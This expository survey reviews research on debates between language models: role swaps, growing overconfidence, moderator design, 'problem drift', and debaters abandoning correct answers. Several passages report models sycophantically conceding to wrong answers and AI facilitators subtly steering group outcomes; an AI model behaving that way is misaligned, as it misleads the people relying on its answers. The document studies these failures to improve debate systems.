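Debaters can also swap roles, as models did in the early *CAMEL* runs by Li and colleagues. *Under the Surface* (2024) describes a simple way to detect this in *CAMEL*-style conversations, where the instructing model should write "Instruction:" and the other "Solution:". A program counts a swap if a message contains only the wrong label. If the message contains neither label, the program counts an interruption, which is often an apology or empty praise.

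In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) measured how often GPT-3.5 lost an assigned nationality. Groups of five agents answered a question on international affairs privately, discussed it, and answered again in private. A program searched the discussions for agents who used phrases such as "As the French agent" when they had been assigned a different nationality. In one debate on admitting Ukraine to the European Union, the Spanish agent began a message with those words.

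Such slips occurred about once in 200 messages when the instructions called for collaboration. They were at least ten times rarer when the instructions called for debate and told the agents to stand firm, so an instruction to keep the role probably helps. The paper gives the debate rate as both 0.018 per cent and one in 2,000, which is 0.05 per cent, and its abstract contradicts these results by claiming that debate instructions increase inconstancy.

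An agent can keep its name and still change its opinion. Even when all five agents started with the same answer, about 15 per cent of them gave a different one after the debate. In about 1 per cent of cases, the agent's final answer was neither its original one nor one raised in the debate. Some agents also changed their position in the opening message, before anyone else had spoken. Baltaji and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which named the other participants, so it may be safer to tell a debater only what it needs to know about its opponents.

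A search for labels would miss all of these changes. A monitor would do better to read as GPT-4 did in the DEBATunE test, without knowing the assigned side, so that the label can't mislead it. The problem has persisted since GPT-3.5. *PICon* (2026) used chains of linked questions to compare 63 people with eight systems that play personas. It checked whether each speaker contradicted itself, contradicted known facts, or changed its answer when asked again, and no system did well on all three. These were interviews, though, and a debate adds an opponent who is trying to change the speaker's position.

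### Growing more confident whatever the other side says

In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the models had the opposite problem. After each of three speeches, each debater privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. When different models debated each other, the average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches, when neither had seen the other's case, and 83.3 after the closing speeches. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides finished above 75.

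One side wins each debate, so the average of well-judged bets, taken over both sides and all debates, has to be

$$\frac{\bar{p}_{\text{for}} + \bar{p}_{\text{against}}}{2} = 50$$

Prasad and Nguyen call it a logical impossibility for both sides' bets to be above 75. That is slightly too strong, because each debater bets before seeing the other's latest speech, and both may have reason for optimism after speaking well. But they can't both have reason for such optimism on average, and not having seen the other's speech gives them no reason to raise their bets from round to round.

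They repeated the experiment with copies of the same model, and tried several prompts that might reduce the rise.

| Condition | Opening bet | Closing bet | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 10.3 |
| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Copies, told that the opponent is highly skilled | 63.9 | 70.6 | 6.7 |
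| Copies, told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| Told to reason from another perspective | 71.0 | 76.7 | 5.7 |
| Told to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.1 |

Asking the debaters to consider why the opponent could win reduced the rise in confidence most, and Prasad and Nguyen recommend it. But the debaters who were told that their chance of winning was 50 per cent finished much closer to that figure, at 57 instead of 70. A moderator who plans to use the bets should probably use both prompts, though the study tested them separately.

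The bets may not measure belief, because a debater told to win might bet on itself to play its role. When its private reasoning contained a number, the bet sometimes didn't match it (in 9 per cent of cases between different models, and 20 per cent when the bets were visible). Either way, a debater's rising confidence gives a moderator little evidence about whether its side is right.

This result seems to conflict with the growing agreement in Ko and Geiping's debates, but the formats differ. Ko and Geiping's models chatted for 20 turns, while Prasad and Nguyen's gave three speeches and, in the second, had to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it. That rule leaves much less room for compliments. A short, strict format may therefore help keep the sides apart, but it may also make debaters too sure of themselves. The ten models date from early 2025 or before and include Claude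 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini.

### A weak role prompt and a better one

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. Suppose two copies of a model debate whether a town should close its high street to cars, and the copy on the "against" side gets this system prompt:

> You are taking part in a discussion about closing the high street to cars. You are against it. Be thoughtful and open to other views.

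The likely failure is a slide towards agreement. The other debater brings up cleaner air, and this one replies that the point is excellent and that the town could perhaps start with weekends. It has followed its last instruction at the expense of the one before it. It has no reasons to fall back on, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes granting a point from giving up the side. A revised prompt could read:

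> You are the AGAINST speaker in a debate with assigned sides. You are presenting a case, which need not be your own opinion. The messages you receive come from the FOR speaker. Argue that the town should not close the high street to cars. Your reasons are that disabled residents need to park near the shops and that the traffic would move to streets with schools. Begin every reply with "AGAINST:". Quote one claim from the last message and answer it, then develop one of your reasons. If a claim is correct, grant it and explain why the street should still be open to cars. Do not write the FOR speaker's part. If you cannot argue this side, write "CANNOT ARGUE" and explain why.

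The supplied reasons follow DEBATunE, and the quotation rule follows Prasad and Nguyen. The label lets a program detect a swapped role, as in *Under the Surface*. The last line lets the model refuse openly, so the program can distinguish a refusal from a vague answer and replace the debater before the debate starts. The debater is allowed to grant a point because one that can never concede may have to defend a false claim, which makes its case worse and the debate less informative.

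If the developer wants to know the debater's confidence, it is safer to ask separately, outside the transcript, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did for their ratings. The revised prompt still can't change the model's built-in opinion, and by the tenth reply the prompt will be far from the most recent text. Repeating the assignment before every speech, as Rennard and colleagues did, is an easy precaution, although they didn't test whether it helps.

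## What a moderator can do during the conversation

A debate between models with careful system prompts can still go wrong ten turns in, when much of the text each model reads comes from its opponent. A moderator can add new text at that point. Its designer has to decide what the moderator reads, what it may do and when it may speak. Experiments so far suggest that the timing is hardest to get right.

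### What the moderator reads

Hu and colleagues' moderator reads only the latest round, so it can miss slow changes. Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, gave their moderator the whole transcript instead. In their experiment, GPT-3.5 tried to convince an opponent, played by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, of a claim such as "It should be illegal to declaw your cat". Long debates tended to drift toward common ground or pleasantries even though the prompts forbade it, so the program limited every debate to ten rounds and used four moderating models to detect problems earlier.

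After each round, the program sends the full transcript to a master moderator, which passes the relevant parts to three subordinate moderators. One checks whether the opponent is now convinced, another whether the debate is still on topic, and the third whether the two models are just repeating pleasantries. The master uses their findings to decide whether the debate continues. It can end a debate that has gone off topic, but it can't steer it back.

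Payandeh and colleagues split the work to improve accuracy. They had noticed that models followed a system prompt less reliably as it grew longer, and one moderator with three jobs would need a long prompt. The split also lets a developer test each check separately. But every round needs several more model calls, and a subordinate can judge only the excerpt that the master chose for it. The experiment didn't include a single moderator doing all three jobs, so it doesn't show how much the split helped.

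Google's PaLM moderated the debates, and GPT-4 replaced it on sensitive topics that PaLM refused to discuss. The moderator sometimes ended a debate too early or misreported the opponent's position. These errors directly affected the results, because the moderator also recorded whether the persuader had succeeded. The results show GPT-4 coming to agree with 67 per cent of claims backed by fallacies and 37 per cent of those backed by logical arguments, but the moderator's error rate is unknown.

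A moderator can also have access to too much information. If it has the answer key, its questions may give the answer away. If it reads the debaters' private bets, it may reveal which of them has doubts.

### What it may do

In the loop described at the start, the moderator returns either a message or STOP. A message can serve several purposes, and some systems also give the moderator actions that the program carries out whether or not the debaters cooperate.

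| Action | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | Gives a debater something specific to answer | The wording can suggest the answer |
| Redirect | Brings back a neglected subject or the original question | May cut short a useful detour, and may work for only one reply |
| Summarise | Keeps a long debate within a model's input limit | Omissions and errors replace what the debaters wrote |
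| Allot turns | The program enforces it | Can favour one side |
| Interrupt | Saves text and stops repetition early | May cut off a point before the debater has made it |
| Have a turn redone | Removes a bad turn from the transcript | Someone has to know that the turn was bad |

Summaries need particular care when they go in the system prompt. Payandeh and colleagues used a separate memory model that condensed the oldest messages whenever the transcript exceeded a model's input limit. It left the opening message and the latest reply intact and added the summary to the system prompt. Under OpenAI's rules, text there takes priority over the opponent's words. If the summary wrongly records that a debater conceded a point, the debater may well treat the concession as settled.

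Assigning turns gives a moderator firmer control than making requests, but it can favor some participants. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations in which the program gave each turn to the participant whose private thoughts scored highest for motivation to speak. This imitates natural conversation, where people don't wait for a fixed slot. However, a model that rates its own thoughts highly will speak more often, and a moderator may have to call on the others by name.

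### Steering the subject and the outcome

A moderator's questions may help keep models on a topic. In informal logs from 2026, a Gemini, a Claude Opus and a GPT model discussed speculative ideas about decision theory and the cosmos, and the experimenter counted how often seven groups of concepts came up. When a moderator asked questions, all seven stayed in use for 30 turns. In an undirected chat of 60 turns, cosmic decision theory and simulated worlds faded after about 15 turns, and the models moved on to governance.

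However, the models in both conversations had also received a document about these ideas, so the questions were not the only influence. In a panel with a moderator but no document, simulated worlds hardly came up and governance dominated the later turns. The questions seem to have kept the models discussing ideas that the document introduced. Their numbering suggests a prepared list, but it is unclear whether a model, a person or the program put them to the panel. Each version ran once, except for one that ran twice.

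In that repeated version, the document set the models' credence in the ideas at 10 per cent, but Gemini claimed 90 per cent. It never corrected this in one run, and corrected it at around the fifteenth turn in the other. In the uncorrected run, the concept counts looked much the same as in a panel whose document specified 90 per cent, so a moderator that checks only the subject of a conversation would have missed the mistake.

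The experimenter also concluded that the models' texts converged more without a moderator. The distance between speakers did fall more in the undirected chat, but it started higher and settled at about 0.25 to 0.3. In the moderated panel, it dipped to about 0.2 before some speakers moved apart again. Both patterns are weak evidence because there were so few runs.

In the experiment with two contrarian debaters described earlier, Reza tested a moderator that steers towards an outcome. Under the neutral chair, many of the 100 debates ended with agreement scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where 1 means that the two final positions have the same embedding. Under the consensus builder, fewer debates ended below 0.7, and the most common scores were between 0.8 and 0.95. Reza reports the distributions but not the averages, and similar wording is only a rough sign of agreement.

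The debaters' self-reports barely changed. Average confidence stayed at about 0.78, and ratings of "cognitive dissonance", the inner conflict of changing a belief, differed by 0.001 between the two conditions. But the variety of their arguments changed differently under each moderator. Under the neutral chair, it fell after the first round and then stayed roughly level. Under the consensus builder, it fell, rose slightly in round 3 and fell again. Reza interprets this pattern as the debaters returning to broader ideas in search of new common ground.

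Reza calls the debates with low agreement "failure cases", which fits the consensus builder's aim. But the debaters had instructions to be contrarian and to persuade, and by that standard a firm disagreement is a success. Most pairs also don't need a moderator to push them toward agreement. Two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, argued as an "analyst" and an "ethicist" under a neutral moderator and already averaged 0.88 after three rounds.

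### When the answer gets worse

A debate can stay polite and on topic and still end with a worse answer than it had at the start. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call this "problem drift", a systematic loss of performance as the debaters gradually diverge from the task. They had three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each with an expert role generated for the task, discuss a question for seven rounds. The copies voted on an answer after every round, and each saw only the previous round and the latest agreed answer.

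Let $s_r$ be the score of the answer after round $r$, from 0 for wrong to 1 for correct. The change in each round is

$$\text{FOCUS}_r = s_r - s_{r-1}$$

and a debate drifts if these changes add up to less than zero over a run of rounds. Over the whole debate the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{r=2}^{7} \text{FOCUS}_r = s_7 - s_1$$

The measure therefore shows only whether the answer got worse, regardless of what the debaters discussed. A debate counts as recovered if a later answer scores at least as well as the one before the decline.

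Becker and colleagues also tried measuring departure from the topic directly, by comparing embeddings of the debaters' messages with an embedding of the task. This measure had almost no correlation with the change in the answers (0.024). Embeddings are a crude way to judge relevance, but the result is a reason to be cautious about topic checks like the one Payandeh and colleagues used, because debaters can stay on topic and still persuade each other to abandon a correct answer.

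| Task | Better after round 7 than round 1 (%) | Worse (%) | Drifting debates that recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 26.5 | 69.5 | 19.8 |
| Summarising news (XSum) | 37.9 | 54.1 | 19.0 |
| Translation (WMT19) | 13.2 | 69.9 | 8.5 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 3.7 | 5.8 | 18.5 |
| Filling in a missing word (WinoGrande) | 6.8 | 8.6 | 39.4 |
| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 3.8 | 4.7 | 39.1 |
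| Expert science questions (GPQA) | 8.1 | 8.7 | 23.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 4.0 | 8.7 | 25.9 |
| Everyday morality (ETHICS) | 5.7 | 8.2 | 45.4 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 6.1 | 11.8 | 44.7 |

In all ten tasks, debates ended worse than they began more often than they ended better. Counting drift that later reversed, 75 to 89 per cent of debates drifted on the three writing tasks, 21 per cent on exact instructions, and 7 to 16 per cent on the rest.

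The figures for writing probably overstate the damage. Becker and colleagues scored those answers by their similarity to a reference text, so a harmless change of wording can count as drift. In one translation debate, the agents had agreed on "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending" when one proposed replacing "statement" with "assertion" to sound more formal. Drift on a multiple-choice question is rarer but more serious, because the agents give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

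Eight human experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and marked the errors in each. They found a lack of progress in 60 excerpts, low-quality feedback (such as too much criticism or agreement) in 45, and a lack of clarity in 43. Failure to follow the task, which includes going off topic, appeared in 35. Knowledge gaps and logical errors appeared in 28 each. The experts saw none of the listed problems in 29 excerpts.

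A lack of progress can't lower a score by itself, because the score changes only when the answer does. Becker and colleagues suggest that debaters who have run out of things to say start making small, unnecessary edits, some of which make the answer worse. This is plausible and would explain why so many debates get worse after an early agreement. But the experts read only the round where a debate drifted and the round before it, and they saw no debates that didn't drift. Repetition and poor feedback might be just as common in those.

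### Detecting drift and correcting it

In real use, a moderator doesn't have the correct answers, so it can't calculate FOCUS. Becker and colleagues built DRIFTJudge, a detector that runs on the same model as the debaters, compares the answers from two successive rounds and flags a decline. On MMLU-Pro it caught 57 per cent of the declines and correctly left 92 per cent of the other rounds unflagged, but only 15 per cent of its flags were right.

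The flags are so unreliable because declines are rare. If $\pi$ is the share of rounds in which the answer gets worse, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{0.57\,\pi}{0.57\,\pi + 0.08\,(1-\pi)} = 0.15$$

which gives a $\pi$ of about 0.024, or one round in 40. In 1,000 rounds there would be about 24 declines, and the detector would catch 14 of them. It would also flag about 78 of the 976 sound rounds. Its overall accuracy of 91 per cent sounds respectable, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach almost 98 per cent.

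To correct a bad round, a fourth agent called DRIFTPolicy can read a list of common errors and post advice to the debaters at the end of the round, or the system can delete the round and regenerate it once. Becker and colleagues first used the known answers to trigger each correction at the right moment. Of 373 MMLU-Pro debates, an average of 49 drifted without correction, compared with 40 with advice (about 19 per cent fewer) and 36 with regeneration (about 27 per cent fewer). The 31 per cent in the paper's abstract refers to weaker debaters.

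When DRIFTJudge triggered regeneration, the Llama debaters lost 2.59 points of accuracy over seven rounds instead of 4.65. For Qwen2 7B, a smaller model, advice reduced the loss from 3.66 points to 0.08. So in the best result, the debaters ended about as accurate as they started, which stopping the debate earlier might have achieved with less computation.

It makes sense that regeneration worked better for the stronger model. Some bad rounds are just unlucky, and a second attempt may go better. A false alarm also matters less with regeneration than with advice, because if the program regenerates a sound round, the new one will probably be sound too. Unneeded advice goes to debaters who were doing well, and it comes from an agent whose prompt begins with the statement that the discussion "is going badly".

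### Choosing the moment

*PROMEDIATE* is the most direct test of when a moderator should step in, because it includes runs without one. Liu and colleagues used six training cases from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, including a dispute between a drug company and a health maintenance organization over a contract for a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties. People rated how natural the conversations sounded and checked the measures, but none took part as negotiators.

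After each message, the moderator (which the paper calls a mediator) decides whether to speak. A generic version uses two short prompts, one for when to intervene and one for how. A "socially intelligent" version looks for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication, then scores the need to intervene. If the score passes a threshold, it drafts three strategies and uses the one it rates highest.

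GPT-4.1 was the moderator. It also tracked agreement by inferring each party's position on each topic and scoring how much each pair of parties agreed, from 0 to 1. The table shows the rise in agreement from the first ten turns to the last ten, in percentage points, averaged over 30 runs.

| How the parties behave | No moderator | Generic | Socially intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
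| Avoiding conflict | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Compared with no moderator, the socially intelligent moderator tested by Liu and colleagues added about as much with accommodating parties (3.9 points) as with competing ones (3.8). Liu and colleagues conclude that it is most useful in hard negotiations, between competing parties, and adds little in easy ones. But it seems to add little there only because they also class conflict-avoiding parties as easy, and those parties reached less agreement with either moderator than with none. Parties that avoid conflict settle the easy topics first and sidestep the others, so a moderator that brings up the disputed topics may disrupt a method that was working. With 30 runs in each condition, differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

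Reacting faster didn't make a model a better moderator either. In one scenario that compared different moderators, Claude Sonnet 4 responded soonest after a fall in agreement and gained 4.7 points, while o4-mini responded slowest and gained 9.3. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each intervention handled the problems in the conversation. The ratings were essentially uncorrelated (0.01) with whether agreement then began to rise faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that a good intervention often brings a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowers agreement for a while. That may be right, but the correlation would also be near zero if the ratings didn't measure what makes an intervention work.

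### Interrupting in mid-message

All these moderators wait for a message to end. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes HandRaiser, a system in which a listener can interrupt the speaker. All the participants are language models. The speaker's text arrives in chunks of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), and after each chunk the listener generates "Yes" or "No" to decide whether to interrupt. In the debate task, one debater argues for the correct answer to an exam question and another argues for a wrong one. The moderator asks clarifying questions, may interrupt either debater, and picks the winner.

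Models that were only given a prompt allowing them to interrupt did so too soon. In a meeting-scheduling task, they interrupted after the first chunk of a message 87.6 per cent of the time, although a typical message had nearly four chunks. They then had to ask for what they had missed, and the average conversation grew from 11.5 messages to 15. A separate test with GPT-4o suggests that models interrupt early because they overestimate how much they have understood. In a word-guessing game, even when GPT-4o guessed wrong, it usually rated its understanding of the description as good or full.

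HandRaiser learns from simulated continuations. For each point where the listener could interrupt, the training program plays out the rest of the conversation several times, and compares the results with those of letting the speaker finish. It labels an interruption as good if

$$\Delta_{\text{cost}} < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{\text{perf}} \geq 0$$

where $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ is the expected change in the number of tokens that all the models generate before the conversation ends, and $\Delta_{\text{perf}}$ is the expected change in the success rate. Counting the whole conversation matters, because an early interruption shortens one message and may lengthen the next five.

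The program then trains Llama 3.1 models on these labels. Across the three tasks, HandRaiser used 32 per cent fewer tokens than uninterrupted conversation, with similar or better success rates. In the debates, most of that saving could be achieved without any interruption.

| Debates on 100 exam questions | Correct verdicts, 8B moderator | Tokens | Correct verdicts, 70B moderator | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
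| No interruption | 52.0% | 1,531 | 64.7% | 1,617 |
| No interruption, prompt to be concise | 52.3% | 829 | 65.7% | 847 |
| Interruption by prompt | 53.7% | 1,690 | 65.3% | 1,707 |
| HandRaiser | 58.3% | 782 | 65.7% | 806 |

Asking for concise messages saved 46 to 48 per cent of the tokens, and HandRaiser saved 49 to 50 per cent. The smaller moderator also picked the right side more often with HandRaiser, but the difference is within the margins of error. For debates, a developer should probably try asking for concise messages before training a moderator to interrupt. Asking for concise messages also treats both sides alike, whereas a moderator that is already convinced may cut off the debater who could change its verdict.

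### Learning when to keep quiet

Another test had a model facilitate conversations between people. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, recruited 894 people online and put them in groups of three, each with one Gemini model as the facilitator. Each group discussed a policy, chose a charity to receive a donation, and negotiated over how to split a sum of money. The facilitator could speak at any time. If somebody posted while the facilitator was drafting a message, the program discarded the draft and had the model reread the conversation, so it never replied to an outdated discussion.

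The first 144 groups had facilitators with a separate expert prompt for each task. Liu and colleagues then used these groups' transcripts and survey answers to develop a single set of rules for all three tasks. One model extracted lessons from the conversations, and another turned them into rules. A third compared what the facilitator would do at the same point in a conversation under the new rules and under the previous ones. Rules that repeatedly led to worse choices were removed. The final list had 53 rules, and facilitators used it with another 154 groups.

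The new facilitator spoke less, averaging 4.0 turns per conversation instead of 5.3 and using 29 per cent fewer words. Participants reported less friction and anger (1.42 instead of 1.60 on a five-point scale) and slightly more comfort in speaking. Fewer groups agreed on a charity (84 per cent, down from 88) and fewer negotiations ended in a valid split (77 per cent, down from 85). Neither fall was statistically significant, but both were large enough that the new facilitator may have made these outcomes less likely.

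The comparison is also weaker than a randomized experiment, because the two sets of groups took part in separate studies and the later participants expected less of an AI facilitator from the start. Every group had a facilitator, so the results compare two ways of facilitating but don't show whether the groups needed a facilitator.

The expert prompts told the facilitator not to disrupt a productive discussion but didn't explain how to recognise one. The learned rules tell it to stay silent during rapid exchanges, to wait when one participant has asked another a question, and to wait longer after a controversial claim. In tests on recorded conversations, an AI judge preferred the choices based on the learned rules 74 to 84 per cent of the time, mostly where the facilitator spoke under the expert prompts but stayed silent under the learned rules.

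### Errors of the moderator's own

A moderator's question can suggest an answer. In the invented debate about closing a high street to cars, "Could you both accept closure at weekends?" offers a compromise that neither side had proposed, and a model inclined to please will probably accept it. "Which part of the claim about traffic do you dispute?" doesn't suggest a compromise. In the human study, the learned rules also favour asking one person one focused question and avoiding numerical templates, since a suggested split of the money could become the starting point for the negotiation.

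Pushing for agreement is harder to notice because the result looks like success. Reza's consensus builder raised the agreement scores without any evidence that the debaters had found better reasons. People at least complain about being pushed. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, participants with the expert prompts described the facilitator as rushed and pushy, and said that it paid more attention to some members than to others. A debating model is more likely to comply without objecting. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier studies of people, by Alsobay and colleagues and by Parisi and colleagues, in which model facilitators rarely improved consensus and subtly influenced the outcome, yet participants liked them.

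The remaining error is speaking too often. Each message takes up a turn, adds to the transcript and may respond to a problem that doesn't exist, as most of DRIFTJudge's flags did. Silence has drawbacks too. Participants rated the learned facilitator's contribution to productivity 0.3 points lower than the expert version's, before adjusting for their lower expectations. Liu and colleagues point out that their training scored each decision separately, so it rewarded each silence and ignored the effect of many in a row.

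The learned rules also sometimes let a rapid consensus pass when the AI judge would have questioned it. A group of people can often do without that intervention, because someone who still disagrees may speak up later. Two language models that have just agreed usually go on agreeing, so their moderator should question agreement much sooner than a moderator for people would, and wait longer before interrupting an argument.

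## Debaters who agree too soon

Debaters who agree early may have agreed on a mistake. In the invented debate about shop prices, debater A began with the right answer and gave it up after reading B's wrong one, which is a correct-to-incorrect flip. Such flips matter most when the aim is an accurate answer. A developer can collect several answers and take a vote without any debate, so a debate is worth running only if it does better than that vote.

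### What discussion has to add to a vote

Take three debaters and a question with two possible answers. Suppose each debater is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority vote before any discussion is then right with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

Now suppose that they discuss the question but can't tell a good argument from a bad one. In each round, every debater adopts the last answer of a debater picked at random, possibly its own. If $k_t$ of the three are right in round $t$, each has a chance of $k_t/3$ of being right in the next round, so

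$$E[k_{t+1} \mid k_t] = 3 \times \frac{k_t}{3} = k_t$$

The expected number of right answers stays at 1.8 however long the debaters talk (mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale). Copying eventually brings all three to the same answer, which has a 0.6 chance of being right. Voting then no longer helps, because the debaters no longer make independent mistakes. The chance that a vote gives the right answer has already fallen to 0.611 after a single round.

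Real debaters can judge arguments to some extent. Let $c$ be the chance that debate turns a right majority of two into a wrong one (a collapse), and $d$ the chance that it turns a wrong majority of two into a right one (a correction). If unanimous debaters never change their minds, the final accuracy is

$$0.648 - 0.432\,c + 0.288\,d$$

where 0.432 and 0.288 are the chances of starting with exactly two and exactly one right answer. Debate beats the vote only if $d$ is more than 1.5 times $c$. For debaters who are right with probability $p$, the required ratio is $p/(1-p)$. At 0.8 it is already 4, because good debaters have more right majorities to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. Whether debates do better than this is disputed. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, cite *Debate or Vote* (2025), by Choi, Zhu and Li, among the papers that question the value of debate.

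Random copying is a crude model of a debater. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), derive conformity from how a language model might weigh what it reads. They treat a debater as if it infers a hidden idea $\theta$ behind the text, such as one reading of the question, and then writes a reply from that idea. Their main assumption is that the question and the other replies affect the new reply only through $\theta$. Bayes' rule then gives

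$$P(r_i^{t+1} \mid x, r_1^t, \dots, r_n^t) \;\propto\; \sum_\theta P(r_i^{t+1} \mid \theta)\, P(x \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(r_j^t \mid \theta)$$

with every probability taken from debater $i$'s own model. The factors before the product describe what the debater would write alone. The product, which Estornell and Liu call the skew, contains one factor for each reply from the last round.

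In the shop example, suppose that A alone gives the right reading odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, and that any reply is three times as likely under the reading it supports as under the other. A's own right reply multiplies the odds by 3, and wrong replies from B and C each divide them by 3:

$$2 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A now gives the right reading only a 40 per cent chance. If B and C reached their answers independently, this may be a sensible update. But if they are copies of one model that misread the question in the same way, C's reply adds almost no information, and A gives way too easily by treating the two replies as independent. Counting them as one leaves the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of the right reading, so A keeps its answer.

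Estornell and Liu prove that as more copies of one model join a debate, the chance that the leading idea changes from one round to the next falls to zero. They also prove that as more replies share one idea, that idea comes to determine the next reply and outweighs the question. Finally, they show that the expected share of right answers falls as more debaters share a misconception. The first two results hold in the limit of very large panels, so a developer can't use them to predict how much three copies will conform. Those two results apply whether the majority is right or wrong.

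### How often debaters lose a right answer

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared majority votes taken before and after debate. Panels of three models, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten combinations, debated for two rounds. The questions came from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics), with 100 from each and five repeats.

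| Panel | CommonsenseQA, before → after (%) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
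| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance. A debater was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other debater had given it, and less likely as more debaters shared it. Some debaters that kept a right answer in the first round abandoned it in the second.

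*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* tested larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in debates of five rounds. It took the debates in which the debaters disagreed at the start and at least one was right, and measured the share that did not end with all of them right. On CommonsenseQA, that share was 80 to 86 per cent for pairs and 43 to 52 per cent for panels of three. These figures include debates that ended without agreement, so they overstate how often a wrong answer won. Debaters with high flip rates also scored high for sycophancy (a correlation of 0.90), but GPT-5 mini gave those scores after reading the same exchanges with instructions to look for changed answers, so the two measures were bound to agree to some extent.

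The largest study, *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), recorded 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each between three copies of one model. In 253 of them, a correct majority collapsed, and 149 of these collapses began in the first round of debate. Most of the debates used small open models. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini collapsed once each in 200 debates.

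Debaters can change their answers often without losing many correct majorities. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate (0.71 and 0.73), but Sonnet lost only 2.2 per cent of its correct majorities, while Llama lost 8.5 per cent. Accuracy alone can also hide changes in both directions. On 200 questions, debate moved GLM-4.6 from 152 right answers to 151, because six right answers became wrong and five wrong answers became right.

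### Letting each debater revise alone

In a debate, each model sees the others' answers and also gets a second chance at the question. To separate the effects of these two things, *The Cost of Consensus* compared debate with isolated self-correction, in which each model is asked to revise in the same way but sees only its own last answer. A further control added solutions to unrelated problems. Ten copies of a small model worked on each question for three rounds and then voted. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which has school math problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has difficult science and logic questions.

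| Task and model | Debate (%) | Alone (%) | Unrelated solutions (%) | Right answers dropped in debate (%) | Wrong answers fixed in debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
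| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Self-correction did better than debate in all six rows, though for Llama the difference could be chance. Debate also used two to three and a half times as many tokens, nearly all of them from reading the other solutions. The strongest evidence against debate is Qwen on GSM-Hard, where unrelated solutions helped the model more than solutions to the problem it was solving.

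The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure. In "sycophantic conformity", debaters adopt the most common answer. In "contextual fragility", reading other solutions disrupts a debater's correct reasoning. In "consensus collapse", also called mis-aggregation, the vote produces a wrong answer even though at least one debater has the right one. The panel's coverage is the share of questions on which at least one debater is right.

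The evidence for each kind has gaps. The conformity rate counts all debaters who adopt the most common answer, including those who make a good decision by doing so. The paper calls this rate the strongest predictor of mis-aggregation, but the correlation across its own six rows is negative (about −0.6). High coverage does not show that a debater knew the answer, because ten independent guesses among four options would include the right one 94 per cent of the time.

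The main case of fragility is Ministral on GSM-Hard, where debaters dropped 70 per cent of their right answers. But the program limited replies on that task to 350 tokens. If the published token counts cover a single round, as the prompt lengths suggest, Ministral's replies averaged 338 tokens in debate and 253 alone, so many debate replies probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. On MMLU-Hard, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, Ministral dropped only 14.8 per cent of its right answers.

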